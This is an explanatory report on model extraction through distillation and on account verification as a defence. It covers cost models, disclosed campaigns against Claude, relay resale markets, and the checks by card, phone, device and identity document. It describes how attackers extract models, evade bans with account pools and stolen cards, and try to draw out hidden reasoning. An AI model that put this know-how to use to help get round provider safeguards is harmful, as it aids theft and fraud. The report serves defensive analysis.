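# Account verification and the cost of fake accounts as a defence against model extraction

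## What model extraction is and how account checks are meant to stop it

Model extraction means copying an AI model's abilities or behaviour by sending it many inputs, collecting its answers, and training another model on them. The attacker never sees the original model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and needs only the query access that every paying customer has. Companies provide this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers, usually for a fee. The copy is called a surrogate model, or a substitute model in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

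One defence is for the provider to tie each customer account to something scarce, such as a payment card or a phone number, and close accounts that appear to be used for extraction, so that the attacker has to keep buying new ones.

Extraction attacks on commercial services go back at least to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which demonstrated them against BigML and Amazon. For the simplest models, the attacker didn't need to train anything. A logistic regression multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the service returns that probability, the attacker can reverse the conversion, and each answer becomes one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover the whole model. The most obvious countermeasure was to return less information, for example only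 the predicted class. The attacker then had to train a surrogate model on the answers, which was less effective but could still do harm. Training a surrogate has since become the standard method.

### Copying the skill or copying the model

Whether a copy is good enough depends on what the attacker wants it for. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish two goals for attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct label on an input from the task. Fidelity is the probability that it gives the same label as the original, right or wrong. Suppose the original mislabels 5 of every 100 X-rays. A copy with perfect task accuracy disagrees with it on those 5, so its fidelity is 95%, while a copy with perfect fidelity makes the same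 5 mistakes.

An attacker who copies a model to avoid paying for the API, or to sell a rival product, wants the copy to be accurate. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains that fidelity matters to an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants a copy that behaves like the original in order to practise fooling it or finding out whose data its owner trained it on.

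Fidelity is much harder to achieve. At its strictest, it means functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks for which this takes very many queries. Such a network outputs zero everywhere except in one small region of the input space, and the attacker has to query that region to learn anything about it. With 8-bit pixel values, a network nine neurons wide can require on the order of 256³ queries, about 17 million. That is a worst case, and in the same paper they recovered ordinary two-layer networks exactly. But training a surrogate does not achieve functional equivalence even under ideal conditions. When they ran one training procedure twice with the same data and architecture, they got two different models, because of random starting weights, random data order, and small irregularities in how graphics chips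 compute.

A commercial thief wants an accurate model, which is an easier goal and, with a good method, takes far fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues needed a sixteenth of the queries that earlier attacks used, by using public images and a training method that also learns from unlabelled examples. This makes account checks less effective, because they can only make queries more expensive for the attacker.

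### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. With a language model, the developer sends prompts, keeps the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. There is nothing illicit in the technique itself. AI laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese developers of extraction but also describes distillation as legitimate and useful.

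Distillation becomes extraction when the owner of the model that supplies the answers has not allowed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this "adversarial distillation" and defines it as use that is both systematic and unauthorized. Providers prohibit it in their terms of service. Some observers have limited sympathy for the providers. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that one could accuse the same companies of training on pirated books and scraped web articles.

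Defining extraction by lack of permission creates a practical problem, because a request doesn't show whether it was permitted. *DistillGuard* (2026) observes that distillation queries look just like legitimate ones to the provider. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. Anthropic recognised extraction only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. A defender therefore has to judge histories of requests, which are most naturally recorded by account.

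### The loop

The account-based defence clearly descends from *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which addressed a related attack, adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker without access to the weights finds such inputs by sending long runs of nearly identical queries. Chen and colleagues proposed storing each user's recent queries, looking for such runs, and cancelling the account when one appears. They assumed that each new account imposes some practical burden, such as linking a valid credit card or phone number, and they measured the defence by how many accounts the attacker uses up before succeeding.

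Applied to extraction, the loop has four steps:

1. The provider admits an account against a verification resource: a card, phone number, device or identity document.
2. It watches the account's queries.
3. It blocks the account when the queries look like extraction.
4. The attacker pays for a replacement, and the loop starts again.

The detector doesn't carry over to extraction as easily. Chen and colleagues relied on near-duplicate queries, which the attacks they studied could hardly avoid, but an extraction attacker's queries can be as varied as an honest customer's. Detecting extraction is therefore a separate and harder problem. The economics of the loop still apply unchanged, as a small example shows.

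Suppose a usable copy needs 100,000 answers and the provider blocks each account after 1,000. The attacker needs 100 accounts. At an account price of $0.10 they cost $10 in total; at $50 each they cost $5,000. Changing either number changes the bill in proportion:

| Account price | Blocked after 1,000 answers | Blocked after 10,000 answers | Never blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $0 | $0 |
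| $0.10 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| $50 | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |

The top row shows a provider with a good detector and free sign-up. Each time it blocks an account, the attacker loses only the time it takes to register another. Anthropic describes roughly this experience with services that resell access to its models through large pools of accounts, where a new account replaces each one it bans. The right-hand column shows the opposite mistake, which is strict verification without detection. An account may cost the attacker $50, but if nobody monitors it, they pay once and can extract for as long as they like.

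The example's numbers are round but plausible. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) gives its simulated attacker 102,400 queries to copy small image classifiers. The figure of 1,000 answers per account can be compared with Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts in three campaigns, an average of about 670 per account. That average is only a rough guide to how many answers an account yields before the provider closes it, since it may include accounts that the attackers barely used.

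Whether $5,000 would deter an attacker depends on their other expenses and what the copy is worth. *DistillGuard* mentions a few thousand queries for tens of dollars, which implies about a cent per answer, or $1,000 for the 100,000. Ten-cent accounts would add very little to that, while $50 accounts would multiply the total by six. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a company hoping to save a large part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Even for 16 million answers, at 1,000 per account, $50 accounts would add only $800,000.

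### Why it matters that one company runs the door

An attacker who uses 100 accounts to pose as 100 customers is carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent users. Douceur named the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which is about peer-to-peer systems, where many computers share work with nobody in charge. Such a system might store copies of a file on several machines in case one fails or its operator cheats, but the copies give no protection if those machines are really one machine using several names.

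Douceur asked how a participant could tell that two strangers are distinct. One way is to set each of them a task that uses up resources, such as a hard computational puzzle. He proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ different participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, there is no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent the attack either, because an attacker with enough false identities to meet the vouching requirement can vouch for any number of others. He concluded that without a logically central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under assumptions that no large system meets.

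A company selling access to its own model is a central authority that decides who gets an account and keeps the records in one place. Unlike a loose network of strangers, which has no shared record, the company can compare accounts with one another. It can also recognise a resource that supported an earlier account, such as a phone number, and refuse to accept it again.

Even with central control, a provider doesn't know who is behind an account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each party has exactly one identity, and that in practice this takes a manual or in-person process, which may be costly and slow at scale. A mass-market API provider seems unlikely to interview every customer. Checking cards and phone numbers is cheaper, but it only puts a price on each account and doesn't guarantee one account per person. Douceur's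 first result then applies to budgets, so an attacker with 100 times an ordinary customer's budget can have roughly 100 times as many accounts.

The provider doesn't fully control the price of a fake account either. Douceur warned designers who rely on someone else's identity scheme to be very aware of that dependence. One storage network at the time identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature in the next version of the internet protocol would have undermined this check, though nobody designed the feature with that network in mind. Similarly, a provider that accepts phone numbers as verification depends on how freely phone companies issue them.

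### An attacker who reacts

The worked example assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method after each block. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes method to lower the cost of beating it, which can change every number in the example.

A better training method could reduce the number of answers the attacker needs. If it achieved the sixteenfold saving that Jagielski and colleagues found on image classifiers, the 100,000 answers would become 6,250, the attacker would need 7 accounts, and the $5,000 bill would fall to $350. The exact factor may not transfer to language models, but recent work on them also suggests that better training helps the attacker. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who train the surrogate further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.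 They found that this extra training makes it easier for a distillation attack to work, and that it broke some defences that had looked effective straight after distillation.

The attacker can also try to make each account last longer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) models the attacker as K accounts that send T queries each and all resemble benign users, and argues that this readily circumvents existing detectors. That assessment may be harsh, since the paper proposes a rival defence. A detector can also be useful without catching anyone, because an attacker who has to keep T low to stay unnoticed needs more accounts to send the same number of queries, which raises the cost of the attack.

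Chen and colleagues tested their own defence against attackers who disguised their queries, and reported that it held. The result is encouraging, but the test involved a different attack and low-resolution images. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who proposes a distillation defence should state the attacker's query budget, the attacker's data budget, and how the attacker interacts with the API. In their case study, the verdict on a single defence changed with those assumptions. Account checks act mainly on the query budget. An attacker who already has plenty of good training data needs fewer answers, and so fewer accounts.

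### What account checks leave to other defences

An account check has no effect on answers that an attacker has already collected, but other defences act on the answers themselves. Output perturbation alters the model's responses so that a surrogate learns less from them, ideally without making them less useful to honest customers. Watermarking puts a detectable trace in the outputs, which can help the owner show afterwards that someone trained a model on them. With hidden reasoning, the provider shows the final answer but withholds the model's step-by-step working, which is especially valuable as training material.

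Attackers have tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of such attempts fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI was testing its own product, and the drop may matter less than it seems to, because Javaheri and colleagues got equivalent gains in reasoning from data that current APIs readily provide, without extracting the full hidden traces.

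Model extraction can also be done without fake accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations with the models. Those people hold legitimate accounts, so stricter sign-up checks would not block them.

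## Who extracts models, and through which accounts

Most published figures on extraction campaigns come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and doesn't offer them commercially in China. In 2026 it accused seven Chinese AI developers of extracting Claude's abilities. All seven build their own models, so accuracy presumably matters more to them than fidelity.

### The disclosed campaigns

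In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had made over 150,000 exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million, and MiniMax over 13 million. The three companies used about 24,000 accounts between them. They mostly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools, and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces the scores needed for reinforcement learning. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

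Anthropic next accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, in a June 10 letter to the two leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The campaign ran from April 22 to June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning.

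Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives much larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July, which can't be added to the June figure because the two periods overlap. It also attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, over 3.4 million to Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in 17 days, and over 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. DeepSeek made over 12.1 million in 14 days of July, about 80 times Anthropic's February count for it.

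Some of that growth may reflect better detection, and some a new way of collecting data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded requests from their own customers to Claude and built training data from the exchanges. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, its own model. These prompts come from people doing real work, which presumably makes the extraction even harder to recognise. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), new methods have since cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

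Other providers have disclosed less. Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attacks by private-sector entities worldwide, which suggests that the attackers are not only Chinese laboratories. The campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini was an attempt to make the model reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. That is a small fraction of what Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted that OpenAI had long accused DeepSeek of distilling its models but had not given a detailed explanation as of February.

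### How much each account yields

Anthropic has disclosed enough to compare the February average of about 670 exchanges per account with four others:

| Traffic | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 |
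| Alibaba | 45 days, April to June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

The averages differ by a factor of 50, and each obscures large differences within it. The February figure combines three very different campaigns. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, its accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, while those of the other two companies averaged about 600 or fewer.

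An average also doesn't show how unevenly the accounts were used. Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts could mean that every account made about 670, or that 4,000 accounts made 4,000 each and the provider closed the other 20,000 before they made any. Closing every account after 1,000 exchanges would have no effect in the first case, but in the second it would cut the attacker's total from 16 million to 4 million, unless the attacker bought more accounts. The provider can tell from its logs which case applies, but an outsider who knows only the two totals can't.

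At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. At that rate, an account passes the average account's 45-day total of 1,150 in less than a day and a half, so a provider that reviews suspicious accounts once a week would catch it far too late.

Not every exchange gave the attacker a new answer to train on, either. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days as the 770,609 in the table, and says most of them were used to clean up outputs Zhipu had already collected. If they all ran through the same 273 accounts, the average would be about 11,000 exchanges per account. These figures also leave out any accounts Anthropic didn't find, which may well be the ones that lasted longest.

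### Attribution, and the replies to it

The name on a fake account doesn't show who controls it, so Anthropic relied on other evidence. In February it listed correlated IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched the company's public product roadmap.

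Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, and several independent traces pointing to one company are better evidence than a single internet address. But Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence it holds without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions or the counts. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, presents the claims against the Chinese companies as allegations.

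Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that extraction lets Chinese laboratories get around them. Its letter about Alibaba reached the senators ahead of a hearing on AI. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was asking the government for help because current export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation. The numbers may still be accurate, but Anthropic has little reason to choose the more cautious way of counting.

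The accused companies have said little in the press reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in June, and neither did Z.ai in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, another Reuters story. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts* again raised the objection about pirated books, noting that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle such claims. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where industry standard practice begins. These objections concern whether extraction is wrong and do not address whether it took place on the scale Anthropic describes.

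Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued its own warning in April 2026, both misread the large pools of proxy accounts as something a few laboratories designed to extract models. She describes a much bigger market that operates in public and serves professors, students, hobbyists and working programmers who just want to use Claude.

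The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Anthropic said in February that the laboratories used commercial resellers that also had other customers. But if Qian is right, many of the accounts in these pools would exist even without extraction, so driving away one laboratory would not empty a pool.

### The routes to a model

An attacker can reach the same model in several ways, which differ in cost and in who checks the customer at sign-up.

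| Route | What access officially costs | Who runs the sign-up |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API account | A fee for each token (a short piece of text) | The model's developer |
| Subscription | A flat monthly fee | The model's developer |
| Free tier or sign-up credit | Nothing, up to a limit | The developer or a partner company |
| Cloud platform | A fee for each token, often after free credit | The cloud company |
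| Relay | No official price; usually far below the developer's | The relay, often without asking for personal details |

Direct API accounts are billed for every query, so an attacker who pays the bill gains nothing from having many accounts except protection against blocking. That changes if someone else pays, and Anthropic says that resellers use stolen cards and API keys that belong to legitimate companies. A stolen key also makes the attacker's queries appear to come from a real customer who passed every check.

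Subscriptions have a different weakness. Because the fee is flat, a heavy user can consume far more than the same money would buy at API prices. Qian reports that resellers divide one $200-a-month plan among several people, each with an hourly quota, and also exploit corporate and educational discounts.

Free credit gives people a reason to open many accounts even if they have no interest in copying the model. Qian mentions a $5 credit for new Anthropic API accounts. Okta, which sells sign-in and identity software, found in 2026 that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offered new customers $100 in credit to spend on AI models and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Start-up programmes offer far more, which Okta puts at $25,000 to $100,000 per company for Anthropic and up to $350,000 for Google. One start-up account with $100,000 of credit is worth as much as 20,000 accounts with $5 each,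 so a provider can't estimate its loss well from the number of fake accounts unless it also knows how much each one could spend. In February Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups as the pathways that fraudsters exploited most, and said it had tightened verification for all three.

Customers can use Claude through AWS or Google's cloud without opening an account at Anthropic, so the cloud company controls sign-up. The networks Anthropic described in February spread their traffic across its own API and these platforms. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, traced a supply of cheap Claude access to a less obvious source, free AWS accounts that open Kiro, an Amazon programming tool that uses Claude. Douceur's warning about relying on someone else's identity scheme applies here, because stricter sign-up at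 Anthropic does not block accounts that Amazon accepts.

A relay hides its customers from the provider. It sends each customer's request through one of the accounts it controls and returns the answer, so the provider sees the relay's account and address, and the customer doesn't need an account. One network that Anthropic reported in February held more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic said that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The provider therefore can't assume that an account has only one user, or that all the suspicious requests from it come from the same attacker.

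### The resale market

In China these relays are called transfer stations. Qian describes a chain of specialists, with almost nobody running all of it. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide phone numbers and payment cards. The relay operator pools the accounts and sells access to programmers, companies and smaller resellers. When a provider shuts down one relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Dekker found a similar division of labour in the Chinese-language Telegram channels he studied, where some sellers openly advertised access as suitable for distillation and others offered records of bulk usage.

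The prices are remarkably low:

- Qian found a usual rate of 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, and puts the discount at 70 to 90%.
- *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a LessWrong post by a Chinese citizen, mentions dozens of relays on the shopping site Taobao at a fifth to a tenth of the official price.
- Okta found an English-language reseller charging 5 to 15%, depending on the model.
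- Dekker found access through Kiro accounts at 6%, or six cents on the dollar.

At six cents on the dollar, queries that would officially cost $1,000 cost $60.

These are advertised prices, and relays don't always deliver what they advertise. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, who found that many substituted cheaper models for the ones they sold. Access labelled "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.00% on a medical benchmark, against 83.82% for Google's official API. This is a bigger problem for someone trying to copy Gemini than for a programmer, because the copier would be training a surrogate on a weaker model's answers. A careful attacker has to test what a relay sells or control the relay.

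MiniMax may have chosen the second option. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The relay offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the relay is meant to gather other people's exchanges for training.

A relay's low prices matter for the defence because they put a rough limit on what it can pay for accounts. The reseller in Okta's research said it relied on accounts with AWS's $100 bonus credit. At 5 to 15% of the official price, that credit brings in $5 to $15, so the reseller can't pay more than that for each account unless it has other income. A check that raised the price of such an account to $50 would make it lose at least $35 on each one, even though $50 is a trivial sum for an AI laboratory.

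But relays may well have other income. Every prompt and answer passes through the operator's server, and records of programmers working with Claude make good training data. Several Chinese developers say that cheap access is only a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from these logs. Qian was cautious about this, noting that nobody had verified systematic sales. Anthropic has since reported that SenseTime used transcripts bought from third-party vendors. This is again Anthropic's own claim, but it makes the developers' account more plausible. A relay that sells its logs can afford more expensive accounts than its token prices suggest, which also changes the attacker's costs.

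Nobody seems to know how large the market is. Okta found two resellers that had accidentally exposed their user counts. Both had fewer than 1,000 users, and one had 881, of whom 872 were active. Okta judged that the Chinese-language services are more numerous and much larger. In the channels that Dekker followed, mentions of Kiro accounts rose from a few hundred a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer, though people can mention an account many times without buying one. Qian cites Singapore's Claude use per person, which was the highest in the world in April. Most of the 5,380 accounts behind Moonshot's forwarded requests also appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. This evidence is only suggestive, because a rich city with many software companies might use Claude heavily anyway.

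### A profile of the attacker

A provider should write down which attacker it has in mind before it judges a defence. The table profiles two attackers, a large developer and a small team. The large developer's profile uses Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba and the routes and losses from Anthropic's September report. The small team is invented.

| | Large developer | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | $1,000 |
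| Answers needed | Up to 28.8 million | 100,000 |
| Deadline | 45 days | None |
| Routes | Two separate pools of accounts | A subscription and some free credit |
| Tolerance for losing accounts | Thousands | Two or three |

The budget is the least certain entry, because none of the accused companies has published what it spent. *DistillGuard*'s figures imply a cost of one cent per answer, so 28.8 million answers would cost $288,000. Long programming tasks would cost much more, while relay discounts would lower the cost. The most an attacker would pay depends on the cost of developing the same abilities independently.

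The exchange counts probably overstate how many answers an attacker needs. They include grading, cleaning and ordinary engineering work, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A defender who assumes that an attacker needs 28.8 million answers may therefore think a defence is stronger than it is.

An attacker's deadline determines how many accounts it needs at once. Collecting 28.8 million answers in 45 days means collecting 640,000 a day, which takes 6,400 accounts if each can safely collect 100 a day. Over a year, about 790 accounts would be enough. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours suggests that commercial attackers are in a hurry, so a defence that only slows them down may still be worth having.

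A list of extraction routes should include other companies' models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. Those safeguards were on content, but an attacker could respond to a strict sign-up check in the same way, by extracting a different model from the one the check protects.

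How many account bans an attacker can tolerate depends on its spare accounts as well as its money. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has sometimes banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. Bans that fast would stop a team with three accounts, but when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

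## Choosing what each account must be tied to

A pool of spare accounts costs more to build if each account needs its own card or passport. The increase depends partly on the provider's sharing limit, the largest number of accounts that one card, passport or other verification resource may support.

The choice of resource determines what the provider counts. A phone check counts phone lines, so someone with three phones looks like three customers and a family sharing one phone looks like a single customer. For extraction, the relevant number is how many independent parties hold accounts, and none of the common checks measures that directly. Most checks also happen only once, so they show that somebody had a working card or a genuine passport on the day the account opened, but the account may have changed hands since.

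### Payment cards

When a customer enters card details, the provider's payment processor sends them through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the card is active and that the account can cover the amount, then approves or declines the request. The amount can be zero if the provider only wants to test the card. In some countries the bank also asks the cardholder to confirm the payment in its app.

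Without the confirmation step, approval shows only that the card works, not that the person entering its details is the cardholder. Anthropic has reported that resellers use stolen cards. When the real cardholder disputes the charge, the provider often has to return the money, and by then the attacker already has the model's answers.

The check counts card numbers, and one person can have several. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can get around card requirements with virtual cards, which are card numbers with no physical card. But a company might pay for 30 employees' accounts with one card, so a limit of one account per card would turn away good customers.

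One advantage of a card check is that each new payment tests the card again, even after the account is sold. The buyer can switch to their own card, but the provider can then count that card against its limit on accounts sharing a card.

Most paying customers would have to enter a card anyway, so the check adds no step for them. It excludes people who have no card, and Adler and colleagues point out that payment barriers are hardest on people with low incomes. They also consider such barriers too weak to stop very profitable abuse, which probably includes extraction by a large AI developer.

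### Phone numbers

The provider texts a short code to the number the customer gives, and the customer types it into the sign-up page. This shows only that the customer could read messages sent to that number at that moment. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* requires everyone who opens a Claude account to do this with a number from a supported location.

Anthropic allows three accounts per phone number. OpenAI had the same limit as of June 2026, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Google requires a phone check only sometimes, according to its *Verify your account*, and as of August 2026 it limited the accounts per number but did not publish the limit. It suggests that people whose number has reached the limit use a friend's or relative's, so it openly counts phone lines rather than people.

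Some phone numbers are much easier to get in bulk than others. Internet telephone services (VoIP) can issue numbers without a SIM card, and both Anthropic and OpenAI refuse these numbers. As of August 2026, OpenAI explained in *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice* that it associates them with more fraud and abuse. But Adler and colleagues argue that even requiring unique phone numbers can't establish that two customers are different people, because phone numbers aren't scarce enough.

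Entering a phone code at sign-up doesn't show who uses the account a month later. The provider can send another code when an account's behaviour changes, so that someone who bought the account would need help from whoever has the phone. It can also keep counting banned accounts towards the limit on accounts per phone number. OpenAI frees a number for reuse 30 days after its owner permanently deletes a ChatGPT account, but not if OpenAI disabled the account for breaking its rules.

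The burden on honest users depends on whether they have their own phone. A household of five with one phone can open only three Claude accounts, and someone without a suitable phone can't open any, because Anthropic makes no exceptions. Phone companies also reissue old numbers, so a customer who gets one may find that strangers have already used up its limit. Anthropic can unlink a number from an old account, but it tells people to log in to that account first, which the number's new owner can't do.

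### Devices

A software fingerprint is a description of the customer's machine that a script compiles when someone opens the sign-up page. It includes details such as the browser version, screen size, time zone, installed fonts and small differences in how the graphics chip draws an image. Few machines share the same combination, so the provider can notice when one machine opens twenty accounts. But the details come from the customer's own browser, which can supply false ones. Adler and colleagues say that attackers who change their internet address and browser configuration often evade restrictions, at least for a while. Fingerprints also change when a browser updates, and identical office laptops can be hard to tell apart.

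Hardware attestation is much harder to fake. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip inside the device. The provider sends the device a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the provider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Software on the device can't read the key, so it can't produce a valid signature without the chip.

This establishes that a genuine device took part, but not necessarily which one, because some manufacturers protect customers' privacy by giving a large batch of devices the same key. To count devices, the provider needs an additional mechanism such as Apple's DeviceCheck, which stores two bits per device for an app's developer, just enough to count from zero to three.

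Neither method suits an API well. A customer may sign up in a browser, but the queries come from programs, often on rented servers, and a relay's customers never connect to the provider. Device checks work better for subscriptions that people use through an app. The app can repeat the check at every login and detect a change of device, which may mean that the account was sold or that an honest customer bought a new laptop.

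Most users don't notice a device check, but it affects people who share computers in libraries and schools, people whose second-hand phone has already reached its account limit, and people whose older devices lack the required chip. Fingerprinting also collects information that can identify a person across unrelated websites, usually without their knowledge.

### Identity documents and face checks

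The customer photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software looks for signs of alteration and inconsistent details. The customer may also have to take a live selfie, which the software compares with the portrait on the document. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* and Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* both require the original physical document and do not allow scans, screenshots or digital driving licences.

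Passing an ID check shows that someone who resembled the portrait presented a plausible document. Confirming that a government issued the document requires access to official records, which may be incomplete. In the United States, a service run by the association of motor vehicle administrators checks licence data, but Adler and colleagues note that it doesn't compare the portrait with the photograph on record. They also warn that AI tools can create a realistic selfie of a person holding a supposed licence.

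Anyone choosing a face-matching system should therefore be careful with its advertised accuracy. The false match rate is the share of comparisons in which the system accepts a different person's face. Adler and colleagues quote a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that this rate doesn't account for spoofing. A system that almost never confuses two real people could still accept a forged image.

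An identity check comes closest to tying each account to a separate person, which makes it the most useful check in the block-and-replace loop. If each person can verify only once, the attacker has to find another person after each ban. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation. Its rule used to be looser. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Anthropic mentions no comparable limit on its help page.

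A limit on accounts per person is stricter than a limit per document, because many people have both a passport and a driving licence. But to enforce a limit per person, the provider or its contractor has to keep data to compare with later applicants, such as a name and date of birth or a mathematical description of a face. A stricter sharing limit therefore means storing more personal data, or storing it for longer.

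Even a perfect identity check can't show who will use the account afterwards. Cheng found in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* that real people accept small payments to open and verify accounts for others. Periodically asking for a new selfie would make such an account less useful to its buyer, who would need the original person each time, but it would also interrupt honest customers.

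Those customers must provide much more sensitive information than a phone number. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that from July 8 Anthropic could request a document scan, a selfie and a facial geometry template. Customers could replace a passport if this data leaked, but they couldn't change their faces. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, and the help page doesn't give a period.

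Some people don't have an acceptable document. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have a document but still fail verification. On OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture by mistake and finding that the organisation couldn't try again. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who have used them up, which seems a better way to treat honest mistakes.

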